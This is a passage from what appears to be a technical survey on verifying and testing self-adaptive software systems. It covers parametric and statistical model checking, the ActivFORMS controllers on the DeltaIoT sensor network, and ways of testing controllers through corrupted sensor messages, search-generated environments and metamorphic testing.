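In the retry example, new data change f but not the formula for s. Engineers can prepare the formula for s before deployment and let the controller fill in the latest values, as with the earlier formula for the vehicle's accurate measurements. Parametric model checking produces such formulas automatically by treating the unknown probabilities as symbols.

A common method is state elimination, which removes one state at a time and adjusts the remaining transitions to compensate. For the retry example it works as follows:

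1. Remove "failed". A request could go from "calling" through "failed" back to "calling", with probability fc, or on to "abandoned", with probability f(1 − c). These become direct transitions.
2. "Calling" now has a transition to itself with probability fc. A request may go round this loop any number of times, so add up 1 + fc + (fc)² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − fc).
3. Multiply the other transitions out of "calling" by that sum. Success then has probability (1 − f) / (1 − fc), as before.

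To remove a state e, the tool takes every state a that leads to e and every state b that follows e, and adds P(a, e) × P(e, b) / (1 − P(e, e)) to the probability of going directly from a to b.

The formula also makes the time for each check predictable. Evaluating it takes the same number of operations whatever the values are, so engineers can calculate the running time beforehand (Gainer, Hahn and Schewe, 2018, *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains*). Many ordinary model checkers instead repeat a calculation until the answer stops changing, and the number of rounds depends on the values. For a controller with a deadline, like the vehicle's 2 seconds, a predictable time can matter more than a short average one.

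The controller can also use a formula to calculate how sensitive the result is to each parameter. Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi combine this kind of analysis with runtime verification in *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*. In the retry example, the slope of s with respect to f is −(1 − c) / (1 − fc)². At the current values, the slope is about −0.29, so an error of 0.01 in f changes the success rate by about 0.003. In a system with dozens of parameters, slopes like this show which estimates need more data.

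### Why formulas grow, and what newer tools achieve

The retry formula is short because the model is tiny. *Parametric Markov Chains* (Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein, 2017) gives an example with several parameters in which the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of states. Tools try to keep formulas short by cancelling common factors during the elimination, as one simplifies 6/8 to 3/4, but finding these factors takes a lot of computation when there are two or more parameters. Hutschenreiter and colleagues avoid the search by using an old method for solving equations that divides only by factors already known to cancel.

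Standard tools can take too long to analyse even a small system. *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation* (Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2021) describes a currency-trading system with six operations, each of which can use two services and retry them. The system's Markov chain has only 29 states and 58 transitions, but neither PRISM nor Storm could produce the formula for the system's success rate within an hour.

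Their own tool, fPMC, automatically divides the chain into fragments, finds a formula for each fragment and combines them. It never multiplies everything out into a single expression. These are the times for a simpler version of the trading system, which tries the services for each operation in turn without retries:

| Services per operation | fPMC | Storm | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 s | 0.02 s | 0.5 s |
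| 2 | 2.7 s | 2.3 s | 51 s |
| 3 | 3.6 s | over an hour | over an hour |
| 5 | 8.0 s | over an hour | over an hour |

Across all 21 versions of the system, fPMC found every formula within the hour, while Storm found eight and PRISM four. The hardest version took fPMC 26 minutes, and its formulas contained about 386,000 arithmetic operations. Since the older tools were often faster on simple models, Fang and colleagues suggest a hybrid that chooses a method to suit the model.

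If engineers know what kind of system they are building, they can prepare the fragments by hand. In *Efficient Parametric Model Checking Using Domain Knowledge*, Calinescu, Paterson and Johnson (2018) compiled a library of formulas, including the retry formula, for common patterns such as trying several services in order or all at once. With this library, analysing the trading system took about a third of a second with up to five services per operation, while the standard tools often ran out of memory or exceeded a 15-minute limit. In one comparison, the formulas had 287 operations instead of 285,425, and plotting a graph from them took 2.6 seconds instead of 8.2 hours. However, an expert has to write a new library for each kind of system.

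Gainer and colleagues changed how the tool stores a formula. Their version stores a repeated expression only once and doesn't search for common factors. They tested it on a protocol that sends a file in pieces and resends any that get lost. For a file of 64 pieces, the tool took 33 seconds to derive the formula and evaluate it for about 249,000 combinations of values, or at most 0.13 milliseconds per combination. Storing the formula as a fraction, the usual way, took 1,118 seconds. With 256 pieces, the fractions no longer fitted into 16 gigabytes of memory, but the shared form took at most 40 seconds. Overall, they report speed-ups of 20 to 120 times. But for a server with eight clients, their method did not finish within an hour, and with nine it ran out of memory.

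### Re-checking after a change of structure

Suppose the controller changes the structure of the chain by adding a backup service, which handles each abandoned request and succeeds with probability q. The success rate becomes

s = (1 − f + f(1 − c)q) / (1 − fc)

With q = 0.9, s rises from 0.950 to 0.995. The old formula can't give this answer because it doesn't contain q.

If engineers expect the change, they can include the backup from the start and set q to zero until it is in use. Gainer and colleagues note that a zero probability effectively removes a transition but makes the calculation less efficient. With ten optional components, the controller's formula would cover all ten even when only two were active.

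The alternative is to rebuild the formula while reusing as much of the previous work as possible. Gainer, Hahn and Schewe (2018), in *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains*, do this by marking the states whose surroundings might change and eliminating those last. After a change, the earlier eliminations are still valid, so only the last few steps need repeating.

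One test of the method used Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a device joining a network choose its own address. The device picks an address at random and asks n times whether another device already has it. Increasing n by one adds a single state to the model. When each model was checked from scratch, the work grew in proportion to n. Reusing earlier results kept the work for each increase constant, however large n was. The gains were smaller for a protocol that synchronises clocks, because a change there affected much more of the model. These results count arithmetic operations in a prototype, so they don't show how much time a finished tool would save.

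Other incremental methods keep the structure fixed and recalculate only the parts of the model that a new value can affect. Suppose an order passes through payment, packing and delivery, and never goes backwards. If the delivery figures change, the stored results for what happens inside payment and packing still hold, so the tool recalculates only delivery and combines the new result with them. Compositional checking, which the third Dagstuhl roadmap called space decomposition, uses the same idea. If the three stages succeed with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, an order succeeds with probability 0.941. If delivery drops to 0.95, the controller needs only a new result for delivery and two multiplications to get 0.922. Multiplying assumes that the stages fail independently, which is untrue if a wrong address causes trouble in both packing and delivery.

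### Caching and look-ahead

A faster check may still be too slow if the controller has to repeat it for many configurations. Suppose one check takes 20 milliseconds on the vehicle's computer. Checking all 147 configurations would take 2.9 seconds, so requirement R4 would force the vehicle to zero speed before the controller finished, even if a good configuration existed.

Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks note in *Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification Using Caching, Lookahead and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration* that runtime verification is often too slow and resource-intensive for real systems. They propose caching, lookahead and nearly-optimal reconfiguration as remedies, all borrowed from other areas of software engineering.

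Caching means storing recent results in case the same situation comes up again. Measured rates seldom repeat exactly, so the controller has to round them in a safe direction. If sensor 3 is taking 3.8 measurements per second, the controller can safely use the result for 3.5 to check the throughput requirement R1, because the real sensor delivers more. To check the energy limit R2, it should use the result for 4, because the result for 3.5 would underestimate the energy used.

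Look-ahead means using idle time to prepare for changes that may happen next. While all three sensors work, the controller could find the best configuration for each possible single-sensor failure. That requires up to 3 × 147 = 441 checks, or about 9 seconds at 20 milliseconds each, but no deadline applies because nothing has failed yet. When a sensor fails, the controller only has to look up the answer. Preparing for every pair of failures as well would double the work. Look-ahead helps little if the controller didn't prepare for the change that occurs, and it uses battery power for results the controller may never need.

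Nearly-optimal reconfiguration means accepting a configuration that is good enough instead of examining all of them. For instance, the controller could accept the first one that meets R1 and R2 and costs at most 5% more than the lowest possible cost, if it can calculate a lower bound for that cost. This relaxes R3, which requires the cheapest configuration, to avoid a stop. *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gerasimou, 2016) uses evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter the best candidates so far, to search sets of configurations too large to check one by one. Learned filters can also shrink the set before checking starts.

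Caching and look-ahead help more when conditions recur often. The controller of a website with the same daily traffic pattern might find most answers in its cache, while that of a vehicle exploring unfamiliar water might seldom find one.

### Estimating by simulation

Statistical model checking estimates a probability from simulated runs instead of solving equations. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the study of biological processes in particular spurred its development. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of states in the model, because each run stores only its current state.

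The number of runs depends on how accurate the answer must be. Let e be the largest acceptable error and d the acceptable probability of exceeding it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²)

independent runs. At 95% confidence, d is 0.05. An error of at most 0.05 then requires 738 runs, and an error of at most 0.01 requires 18,445. The formula doesn't involve the true probability or the size of the model. It covers the worst case, so fewer runs are often enough in practice, especially when the true probability is close to 0 or 1.

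In the retry example, the true answer for f = 0.209 and c = 0.8 is 0.950 and the threshold is 0.96. An estimate with an error of 0.05 could be anywhere from 0.90 to 1.00, so it can't show which side of the threshold the true answer is on. The controller needs an error of about 0.01, which takes 25 times as many runs. Rare events can require even more. Checking that a dangerous failure has a probability below 0.001 might require an error of 0.0001, which by this formula takes more than 184 million runs.

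If the controller compares 147 configurations, estimating each at 95% confidence, up to seven of the estimates could be expected to miss by more than the stated error. The controller might well choose one of those seven, because an error that makes a configuration look better also makes it more likely to be chosen. To be 95% confident in all 147 estimates at once, the controller can divide d by 147. For an error of 0.05, this raises the number of runs per configuration from 738 to 1,736, or 255,192 in total. At 0.1 milliseconds per run, they take about 26 seconds, which exceeds the vehicle's 2-second limit. If a filter first reduced the 147 configurations to ten, the controller would need 1,199 runs for each, which take 1.2 seconds in total.

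Kwiatkowska and colleagues say that statistical checking works particularly well for Markov chains when the property covers a limited period. Simulation runs have to end, so a property such as "never fails" is hard to judge from them. The method also has difficulty with models that leave some choices open, such as which of two components acts first. A simulator has to make those choices, and other choices could give a worse result. An ordinary model checker can compute the worst case over all possible choices.

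### How far to trust the result

All these methods give results about the model, and more simulation runs don't make the model more accurate. The controller could simulate the retry example a million times and establish very precisely that the success rate is 0.950 if f is 0.209, but the estimate of 0.209 would still come from 100 real calls and a prior equivalent to ten more.

The Beta distribution shows how uncertain that value is. After the update, there is a 95% probability that f lies between about 0.14 and 0.29. For that range, the formula gives success rates from 0.92 to 0.97, which includes the threshold of 0.96. The probability that the requirement is violated is about 83%. Whether that justifies switching provider depends on how harmful a needless switch would be compared with staying too long. A controller that uses only the average estimate can't weigh these risks, because it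 gets 0.950 whether the estimate comes from 100 calls or 100,000.

Some methods therefore calculate with ranges from the start. In an interval Markov chain, each transition has a lowest and a highest probability, and the model checker finds the best and worst results. Gainer and colleagues' stored formulas can also take ranges as inputs. However, confidence in the result falls as parameters are added, because every range has to be right. Fang and colleagues give an example with two services, each with a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9 at 95% confidence. If the system tries the second whenever the first is busy, its overall success rate is between 0.96 and 0.99, but at only about 90% confidence. With 14 independent parameters, confidence falls to 49%. Keeping it at 95% would require about 99.6% confidence in each of the 14 ranges, which would make them wider.

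The estimates can also lag behind a change, especially after a long, stable history, because the updating formula gives every observation equal weight, however old. Suppose the service has handled 1,000 calls, of which 900 succeeded, when its failure rate jumps from 10% to 22%. After 100 more calls, the estimate of f is still only about 0.11, and the formula gives a reassuring success rate of 0.976. On average, the estimate passes the break-even value of 0.172 about 1,500 calls after the jump. At ten calls a minute, that is two and a half hours of undetected violation. If the controller had started with only the Beta(9, 1) prior, the same jump would take about 15 calls to show up.

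One remedy is to use only the latest 100 calls, so that the estimate would pass 0.172 after about 60 calls. But using fewer calls makes the estimate noisier. Even if the failure rate had stayed at 10%, a set of 100 calls would contain 18 or more failures about 1% of the time, enough to trigger an unnecessary change. A controller that checks every few minutes would get these false alarms regularly. Using the latest 500 calls would nearly eliminate them but would make the delay five times as long.

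The model's structure may also be wrong, and better parameter estimates won't fix that. In the earlier comparison, the controller raised c to 0.9 because the formula predicted a success rate of 0.974. The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success as the original call. Suppose instead that outages cause the failures, so that only 6% of first calls fail but 95% of retries do. With c = 0.8, the system makes an average of 1.2 calls per request, of which 0.25 fail. That gives the observed failure rate of 21% per call, and the success rate per request is 0.95, as calculated. With c = 0.9, the success rate is only 0.959, which still violates the requirement.

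The model was therefore accurate for the configuration in use but wrong for the one the controller chose. Checking it against past data would have revealed the error only if someone had counted first calls and retries separately. After the change, the estimate of f would climb to about 0.30 even though the service was no worse than before. A parameter that moves whenever the controller changes an unrelated setting is a sign that the model lacks a state, in this case one for an outage.

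If engineers can't decide between several model structures, the controller can use all of them. *Taming Model Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems Using Bayesian Model Averaging* (Camilli, Mirandola and Scandurra, 2022) combines the predictions of different models in a weighted average and reports that this was cost-effective in a robotics case study. However, the average can hide a violation predicted by the more probable model. For example, if the outage model had a weight of 70% based on the data and the original model 30%, the combined prediction for c = 0.9 would be 0.963, which meets the requirement even though the outage model predicts a violation. A cautious controller would therefore check the separate predictions too. Averaging also can't help if none of the models describes what is happening, such as when the service starts to report success for requests it has dropped.

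## Adaptation controllers run as verified formal models

A controller with an accurate model of the managed system can still fail because of a mistake in its own logic, such as making a plan and never carrying it out. Engineers can rule out many of these mistakes by model checking the controller's design. They usually then write a program from the design, and the program may behave differently.

In an earlier example, an engineer added a time limit to the model of a controller that could wait forever for a calculation. Suppose a programmer implements this with a function call that returns when the calculation finishes, followed by a line that compares the elapsed time with the limit. If the calculation hangs, the call never returns and the comparison never runs, so the program still has the fault that the model checker found, even though the model is now correct.

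Engineers can generate the program from the model automatically and test whether the two agree, as Zhang and Cheng did in 2006. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) removes the translation into a separate program. Engineers write the MAPE loop as timed automata, which are state models with clocks, and verify them with the model checker UPPAAL. A virtual machine then executes the same automata directly.

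### The DeltaIoT network

Weyns and Iftikhar tested ActivFORMS on DeltaIoT, a network of 15 battery-powered wireless devices, called motes, at KU Leuven, a university in Belgium. The motes control access to laboratories, detect people and measure temperature. They send their data to a central gateway, sometimes through other motes. In each 9.5-minute cycle, the motes send data for 8 minutes, and the remaining 1.5 minutes are for sending them new settings.

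The average packet loss over 12 hours must not exceed 10%, and the network should use as little energy as possible. Radio interference and traffic vary in ways that are hard to predict. If the controller finds no suitable configuration, it falls back to having every mote transmit at full power and send a copy of each packet along every available link towards the gateway. Operators often run such networks this way all the time, which keeps losses low but drains the batteries.

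For each link, the controller calculates the lowest transmission power at which the signal should be at least as strong as the noise. The remaining choice is how to route the packets. Three motes each have two outgoing links and can split their packets between the links in steps of 20%, which gives six options per mote and 6³ = 216 configurations for the network.

### One pass through the executed loop

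A transition in a timed automaton can have a guard, a condition such as "at least 480 seconds have passed" that must be true before the automaton can take the transition. A state can have an invariant, which limits how long the automaton may stay there. Automata coordinate through signals, which one automaton sends by taking a transition marked "data!" and another receives by taking one marked "data?". With an ordinary signal, the sender must wait if no receiver is ready.

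DeltaIoT's controller has one automaton for each MAPE step, and each begins in a waiting state. A pass through the loop works as follows:

1. A signal from the sensor software tells the monitoring automaton that new data are available. It updates the stored figures for traffic, interference, packet loss and energy, and signals the analysing automaton if analysis is needed.
2. The analysing automaton checks whether any of these figures has changed significantly, and whether the motes have the settings that the controller last ordered. If an adaptation is needed, it lists the 216 configurations and signals an external tool, which estimates their packet loss and energy use by statistical model checking.
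3. The analysing automaton waits for the results for up to 8 minutes. If time runs out, it uses the best configuration among those already checked that meet the requirements, or the fallback if there are none.
4. The planning automaton rejects every configuration with an estimated packet loss of 10% or more and chooses the one that uses the least energy. It then lists the necessary changes, such as setting mote 7's power on one link to level 5.
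5. The executing automaton sends the changes to one mote after another, and the loop returns to waiting.

On one occasion, the current configuration was losing 11.3% of packets and using 12.88 coulombs of battery charge. The controller replaced it with one predicted to lose 9.5% and use 12.75 coulombs.

The time limit in step 3 works even if the external tool hangs, because the automaton can leave its waiting state when it receives the results or when the clock reaches the limit. Programmers don't have to reimplement this choice in separate code.

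### Properties checked before deployment

Weyns and Iftikhar provide templates for the four automata, along with twelve types of property to verify. Six examples are:

| Property | In UPPAAL's logic |
|---|---|
| The loop never gets stuck | A□ ¬deadlock |
| The controller carries out every analysis it requires | AnalysisRequired leads to CheckForAdaptationDone |
| If verification takes too long, the fallback strategy follows | VerificationTimeExceeded leads to UseFailSafeStrategy |
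| The controller executes every plan | PlanCreated leads to PlanExecuted |
| An adaptation never produces the wrong result | A□ ¬ResultsIncorrect |
| The fallback strategy can occur | E◊ UseFailSafeStrategy |

Here "p leads to q" is short for A□(p → A◊ q), and E means "on at least one path". The last property is needed because "p leads to q" is true if p never happens, so the third property would hold even if verification never took too long in any scenario UPPAAL examined.

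For DeltaIoT, Weyns and Iftikhar reused 94.5% of the graphical elements in the templates, but 84.2% of the lines of code attached to those elements were new. This code contains the network-specific rules, such as how to select a configuration. It is written in UPPAAL's own language and is part of the model, so the model checker covers it too. Verifying a property took 1.55 seconds on average, and UPPAAL explored an average of 2,630 states.

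### Remaining sources of error

The number of states is small partly because UPPAAL checks the controller in an artificial environment. Extra automata replace the sensors, the effectors and the external verification tool, and supply prepared scenarios. In one scenario, packet loss rises by 20 percentage points and the controller has to adapt. In another, the signal on one link weakens slightly and the current configuration remains the best.

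The guarantees cover only the behaviour that these environment automata exercise. If the effector automaton acknowledges every command, for example, UPPAAL may confirm that the controller executes every plan, even though a single lost acknowledgement on the real network could leave the executing automaton waiting forever. Engineers would have to model lost acknowledgements in the environment to find this fault.

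Ordinary Java code connects the automata to the real sensors and effectors, and engineers have to test it separately. The virtual machine also relies on testing. In *Test Suite ActivFORMS Virtual Machine*, Iftikhar and Weyns describe ten tests, each covering one group of features, such as signals, clocks or loops. Each test runs a small model on the virtual machine and compares the result with an execution saved from UPPAAL. These tests provide useful evidence, but they could miss an error that appears only when a large controller combines several features.

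Engineers who execute models directly must therefore still trust a program, but many controllers share one virtual machine instead of each needing a new program. Weyns and colleagues require evidence for the tools used in perpetual assurance, and engineers can gather much of the evidence for the virtual machine once and reuse it. Calinescu and colleagues benefited from this when they ran the underwater vehicle's controller on an early version of the virtual machine as part of their ENTRUST method.

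The model also differs from reality in its timing. Transitions in a timed automaton are instantaneous, but a processor needs time to execute them. This hardly matters for DeltaIoT, whose controller measures time in seconds and acts once every 9.5 minutes. Weyns and Iftikhar exclude real-time systems and assume that the environment changes much more slowly than the controller adapts.

### Results on the real network

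Weyns and Iftikhar ran the physical network for 12 hours with each of three approaches. The first was the non-adaptive setup with full power and duplicate packets. The other two used the ActivFORMS loop, one with statistical model checking and the other with exhaustive checking in PRISM.

| Approach | Average packet loss | Energy (coulombs) | Time per adaptation | Configurations checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
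| No adaptation | 2.6% | 17.2 | – | – |
| ActivFORMS with statistical checking | 4.9% | 12.5 | 37 s | 216 |
| ActivFORMS with PRISM | 6.1% | 13.3 | 480 s | about 8 |

All three met the 10% limit. With statistical checking, the network used about 27% less energy than without adaptation. PRISM ran out of time after about eight configurations, so the controller had few to choose from.

These results show that adaptation saved energy and that the analysis was fast enough, but not how much direct execution contributed, because Weyns and Iftikhar didn't compare it with a hand-written controller that made the same decisions. Such a controller might have saved just as much energy and differed only in how many faults it contained. They also evaluated only one application.

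The time needed to check every configuration grows quickly with the size of the network. With 25 motes there are 7,776 configurations, and Weyns and Iftikhar calculated from simulations that checking them all would take about 26 minutes, longer than the 8 minutes available. Accepting less precise estimates would reduce this to about 6.5 minutes.

### Replacing the controller while it runs

A new requirement may call for a new controller. For DeltaIoT, Weyns and Iftikhar added a requirement that the average packet delay be less than 5% of a cycle. They wrote a model to predict delay, extended the MAPE automata to use it, and verified the new controller in UPPAAL before loading it.

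The virtual machine can't safely replace the old controller halfway through a plan, because some motes would have new settings and others old ones. It waits for quiescence, which in ActivFORMS means that all four automata are in their waiting states. The replacement then proceeds in this order:

1. The virtual machine stops the old automata and saves their variables.
2. It puts any incoming signals in a queue.
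3. It loads the new automata, copies the old values into the matching variables and initialises the new ones.
4. It starts the new automata and gives them the queued signals in order of arrival.

Without the queue, sensor data that arrived during the replacement would be lost, even if both controllers handled everything they received correctly.

In the test, the old controller ran for 12 hours and the new one for another 12. With the new controller, the average delay fell from 18.6% of a cycle to a level too small to measure. Packet loss rose from 5.78% to 7.10%, energy use from 12.47 to 12.72 coulombs, and verification time per adaptation from 24 to 46 seconds.

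UPPAAL verifies the new controller but not the replacement procedure, for which Weyns and Iftikhar again rely on testing. Designers must also ensure that the controller can reach quiescence and that the copied values are valid in the new controller. If the old controller stored delays in seconds and the new one expected milliseconds, the copied delays would be wrong. ActivFORMS can replace only the controller, since changing the managed system at the same time remains an open problem.

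### When both configurations are correct but the switch is not

The managed system needs similar care when the controller changes it. Cheng and colleagues say that an adaptation has to avoid, for example, losing data or interrupting transactions. DeltaIoT's controller changes only settings, so the motes keep the packets they have stored. Suppose instead that a controller replaces the encryption module in a relay. The old and new modules both encrypt and forward every packet they receive, but they use different keys.

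| Step | Event | Packets waiting in the relay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The old module receives packet 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The old module forwards packet 1 | none |
| 3 | The old module receives packet 2 | 2 |
| 4 | The new module replaces the old one | none |
| 5 | The new module receives packet 3 | 3 |
| 6 | The new module forwards packet 3 | none |

Packet 2 is lost along with the old module's memory. A model checker would find no fault in either module on its own, because each forwards every packet if it keeps running.

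Zhang and Cheng distinguish three ways of making such a switch. In one-point adaptation, the old module works normally until the new one takes over at a single moment. The relay could switch safely after step 2, when it has no packets waiting. But if traffic is heavy, it may always have packets waiting.

Guided adaptation restricts the old module once the controller has requested the switch. The relay stops accepting packets, forwards packet 2 and then switches. The relay reaches quiescence this way if it can still forward its packets, but neighbouring devices must hold theirs in the meantime. Weyns and Iftikhar mention a related method by Nahabedian and colleagues, which automatically computes a controller that steers the system to a safe state for the update and ensures that it eventually happens.

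Overlap adaptation starts the new module before the old one has finished. The new module accepts packet 3 while the old one forwards packet 2, so the service continues without a pause. But the receiver has to accept both keys during the overlap, packets may arrive out of order, and engineers have to verify the two modules running together.

### A logic for requirements that change at the switch

Linear temporal logic is awkward for describing these switches. A formula such as "always use the old key" applies to the whole trace, so the relay would violate it as soon as it used the new key. Researchers have still mostly used this logic. *A Thematic Study of Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Yang, Li and Jin, 2017) reviewed 109 papers and classified six as work on specifying adaptation behaviour. Five of those six used linear temporal logic.

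Zhang and Cheng's extension, A-LTL, adds an operator for adaptation:

φ —Ω⇀ ψ

A trace satisfies this formula if it can be cut into two parts so that the first part is finite and satisfies φ, the rest satisfies ψ, and the two states on either side of the cut satisfy the condition Ω. In the example, φ requires the relay to forward every packet it receives with the old key, and ψ requires the same with the new key. Ω requires the cut to fall where the new module takes over, between steps 3 and 4. Packet 2 then arrives in the first part of the trace but does not leave in it, so that part violates φ and the trace violates the whole formula.

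Goldsby, Cheng and Zhang built AMOEBA-RT, a monitor for such properties. Instrumentation in the adaptive program reports the program's states to a separate checker, which tests whether the trace satisfies formulas in linear temporal logic or A-LTL.

The cut can make some requirements easier to monitor. Like the earlier rule that the system eventually acknowledges every request, "the relay eventually forwards every packet" normally can't be monitored. But once the old module has stopped for good, its part of the trace is complete, and any packet still waiting is a definite violation. By then it is too late to save packet 2, so to prevent the loss, the controller has to check for waiting packets before it allows the switch.

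## Testing against environments nobody specified

Testing runs the software itself, including parts that a formal model leaves out, such as the Java code that connects DeltaIoT's controller to the network. But a test covers only the conditions that a person or a program supplies. Testers of a self-adaptive system therefore have to choose which environments to try and need a way to judge the system's response.

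### Why these systems are hard to test

An ordinary test case consists of an input, an expected output and the conditions under which the test applies. For a self-adaptive system, the input is an environment that changes over time, partly in response to the system. If a website's controller adds a server, response times fall, which changes the controller's next readings. One-way testing, which plays back a fixed list of readings, can't reproduce this effect. In-the-loop testing can, because a simulator or the real managed system reacts to each command. Developers of embedded software have long used both. *A Testing Scheme for Self-Adaptive Software Systems with Architectural Runtime Models* (Hänsel, Vogel and Giese, 2018) proposes a comparable scheme for self-adaptive software.

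The expected output may depend on a trade-off. Znn.com, a news website that researchers often use as an example, can respond to a surge in traffic by adding a server or by sending text without pictures. The right response depends on how much the owners value speed, pictures and money. Engineers can express those preferences in a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, but Weyns and colleagues warn that its runtime effects may not be fully known in advance.

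The system can also change from one test to the next, because it keeps what it has learned. As in the earlier retry example, a controller with a long history can take far longer than a newly started one to detect that a service has got worse. Testers who restart the controller before each test would see only the fast reaction.

### Corrupting the controller's sensor messages

One way to avoid specifying a whole environment is to corrupt the messages that the controller receives. Cámara, de Lemos and colleagues (2014), in *Testing the robustness of controllers for self-adaptive systems*, tested a controller this way. They concentrated on the controller because the managed system could hide some of its faults. Each message contains a timestamp, the name of a variable and its value, and their rules alter one part at a time:

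| Part altered | Examples |
|---|---|
| Whole message | Empty it, or add unprintable characters |
| Timestamp | Remove it, move it by 100 years, or set it to 29 February 1985, which never existed |
| Variable name | Remove it, or substitute another valid name |
| Value | Remove it, or replace it with −1 or a number just above the maximum |

They applied the rules to Rainbow, a framework for building controllers, while it managed Znn.com. In each test, they sent the site heavy traffic until the controller was analysing, planning or executing. They then applied one rule to one kind of message and recorded what the controller did until the adaptation ended.

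About half of the 209 tests exposed a problem. Cámara and colleagues recorded 108 silent failures, in which the controller behaved incorrectly without reporting an error, and three aborts, all caused by a null message that the code couldn't handle. The controller never crashed completely or hung. In some silent failures, it stored a negative response time in its model. In others, it ignored the faulty message and kept the old value, which causes the model to drift without raising an alarm.

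The controller checked only that a timestamp was present, so it accepted readings dated 100 years ago. Cámara and colleagues did not count these as failures, because the model still received the right value. In service, though, a message with an old date may contain old data.

Tests of the controller alone can't measure settling time, the time an adaptation takes to bring the system to the desired state. Cheng and colleagues point out that it has to be measured on the managed system. Cámara, Laranjeiro and colleagues later evaluated the resilience of whole self-adaptive systems.

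### Searching for troublesome environments

Testers can also vary the environment. *Artificial table testing dynamically adaptive systems* (2009) borrows the idea of the shaking table, on which engineers subject model buildings to artificial earthquakes. The method generates both violent and smooth changes in the environment of an adaptive web server. In an experiment with planted faults, both kinds of change helped uncover faults in the adaptation rules.

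Newer methods use the result of each test to choose the next. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues, 2025) describes WPgen, a program that looks for small changes to a planned route that a vessel's navigation software handles badly. WPgen starts from a list of six or seven waypoints and shifts them within set limits. It simulates the voyage and scores the route on two aims, staying close to the original and making the vessel wander as much as possible between waypoints. It then combines and alters the best routes and repeats the process, for 10,000 simulated voyages per search. The resulting routes ought to trigger an adaptation, so developers can use them to test adaptive navigation software once they have built it.

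Nylænder and colleagues compared three versions of WPgen, which differ in their starting routes, with random search. They ran each method 30 times per vessel:

| Vessel | WPgen compared with random search | Unstable legs in WPgen's best routes | Legs that missed a waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariner (tanker) | All three versions better | 81–83% | 0% |
| Remus100 (underwater) | Two versions better, one worse | 20–25% | 5–7% |
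| Nspauv (underwater) | No significant difference | 18–25% | 2–6% |

The version that did worse on Remus100 started only from slight variations of the original route. These results show that guided search is sometimes worth the effort, but Nylænder and colleagues can't yet explain why it works better for some vessels than others. They also kept the simulated environment fixed and varied only the route.

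A search that rewards failure tends to find many versions of the same failure. Ramirez, Jensen and colleagues, in *Automatically Exploring How Uncertainty Impacts Behavior of Dynamically Adaptive Systems*, introduced a tool called Loki, which rewards novelty instead. Engineers give Loki a simulation of the system, a list of possible disturbances with their ranges, and a utility function for each requirement. It then works as follows:

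1. Generate a set of environments, each specifying how likely and how severe every disturbance is.
2. Simulate the system in each one and record how well it satisfies each requirement.
3. Compare these scores with those from other environments. If two runs score (1.0, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.9) on two requirements, the distance between them is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.
4. Calculate each environment's novelty, which is its average distance from the most similar runs. Store the most novel environments in an archive.
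5. Combine and alter environments to produce the next set.

In one experiment, Loki tried 300 environments per trial on a simulated network of servers that copy data to one another. About 62% of the archived environments made the network violate a central requirement at some point. In one case, broken links isolated a server, which then received new data and failed before it could pass the data on. In other environments, the network reconfigured so often that its servers spent much of their time paused, and distributing the data took about 24 extra time steps. Engineers could easily overlook this behaviour because it violated no requirement.

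Random search also found violations in about 143 of 300 environments per trial, but most of the violations resembled one another. Its median novelty score was 28, compared with 96 for Loki. Loki selects for novelty, so its higher score is unsurprising and doesn't by itself show that engineers learn more from its results.

In April 2026, researchers at Michigan State University, where Ramirez and colleagues developed Loki, presented a similar method for testing autonomous cars. The method evolves programs that drive a second car and keeps those that provoke the most varied reactions from the car under test. In several traffic scenarios, it revealed undesirable behaviour, including many unusual cases that might otherwise have been missed.

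Large AI models could also propose scenarios. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* finds few direct applications of such automated testing to self-adaptive systems, but suggests that language models could help work out how a change in the environment affects existing tests. Zheng and colleagues recommend using foundation models as assistants and checking their output independently wherever correctness can be formally specified. They also warn that varied inputs alone provide limited evidence about the safety of a whole system.

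### Whether search can reveal the unanticipated

Loki explores combinations of disturbances that engineers have already listed, within ranges they have chosen. Ramirez and colleagues present it as a response to unanticipated conditions because no person can list every combination a system may meet. If engineers simulate the underwater vehicle with adjustable sensor rates and accuracy, but the simulated vehicle always moves at the speed the controller orders, no search of that simulation would find the fishing net that halves the vehicle's speed.

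Engineers can test against conditions they haven't foreseen by specifying effects instead of causes. If the simulation lets the actual speed fall anywhere between zero and the ordered speed, it covers a net, a strong current, a damaged propeller and causes that nobody has thought of. Similarly, giving the controller a corrupted reading of −1 tests its reaction regardless of what caused the corruption.

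This is a good reply, but it doesn't remove the need for foresight. Someone still has to realise that the actual speed might differ from the ordered speed, and the simulator has to model the consequences correctly. Search also covers very little of the space it is given. Loki's experiment on the server network included seven kinds of failure or noise with adjustable probabilities. With only ten settings for each, there would be 10 million combinations, and 300 runs would cover 0.003% of them. Search can reveal unanticipated combinations and consequences of disturbances that engineers have described, but it can't find kinds of disturbance they left out.

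### Judging a response without knowing the right answer

For some requirements, a monitor can check a simulated run just as it would a real one. Testers have more difficulty judging whether a controller has chosen the best of many configurations, because they would have to solve the same optimisation problem themselves.

Metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing two runs. Testers don't know the right answer to either, but they know how the answers should be related. Suppose the underwater vehicle's controller chooses sensors 2 and 3 at 3 metres per second when the energy limit is 120 joules. With the weights used earlier, this scores 60 + 200/3, or about 127, where lower is better. Testers then raise the limit to 130 joules and change nothing else. If the controller now chooses the same sensors at 2.5 metres per second, which scores 72 + 80 = 152, that choice is wrong, because the first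 configuration is still allowed and has a lower score.

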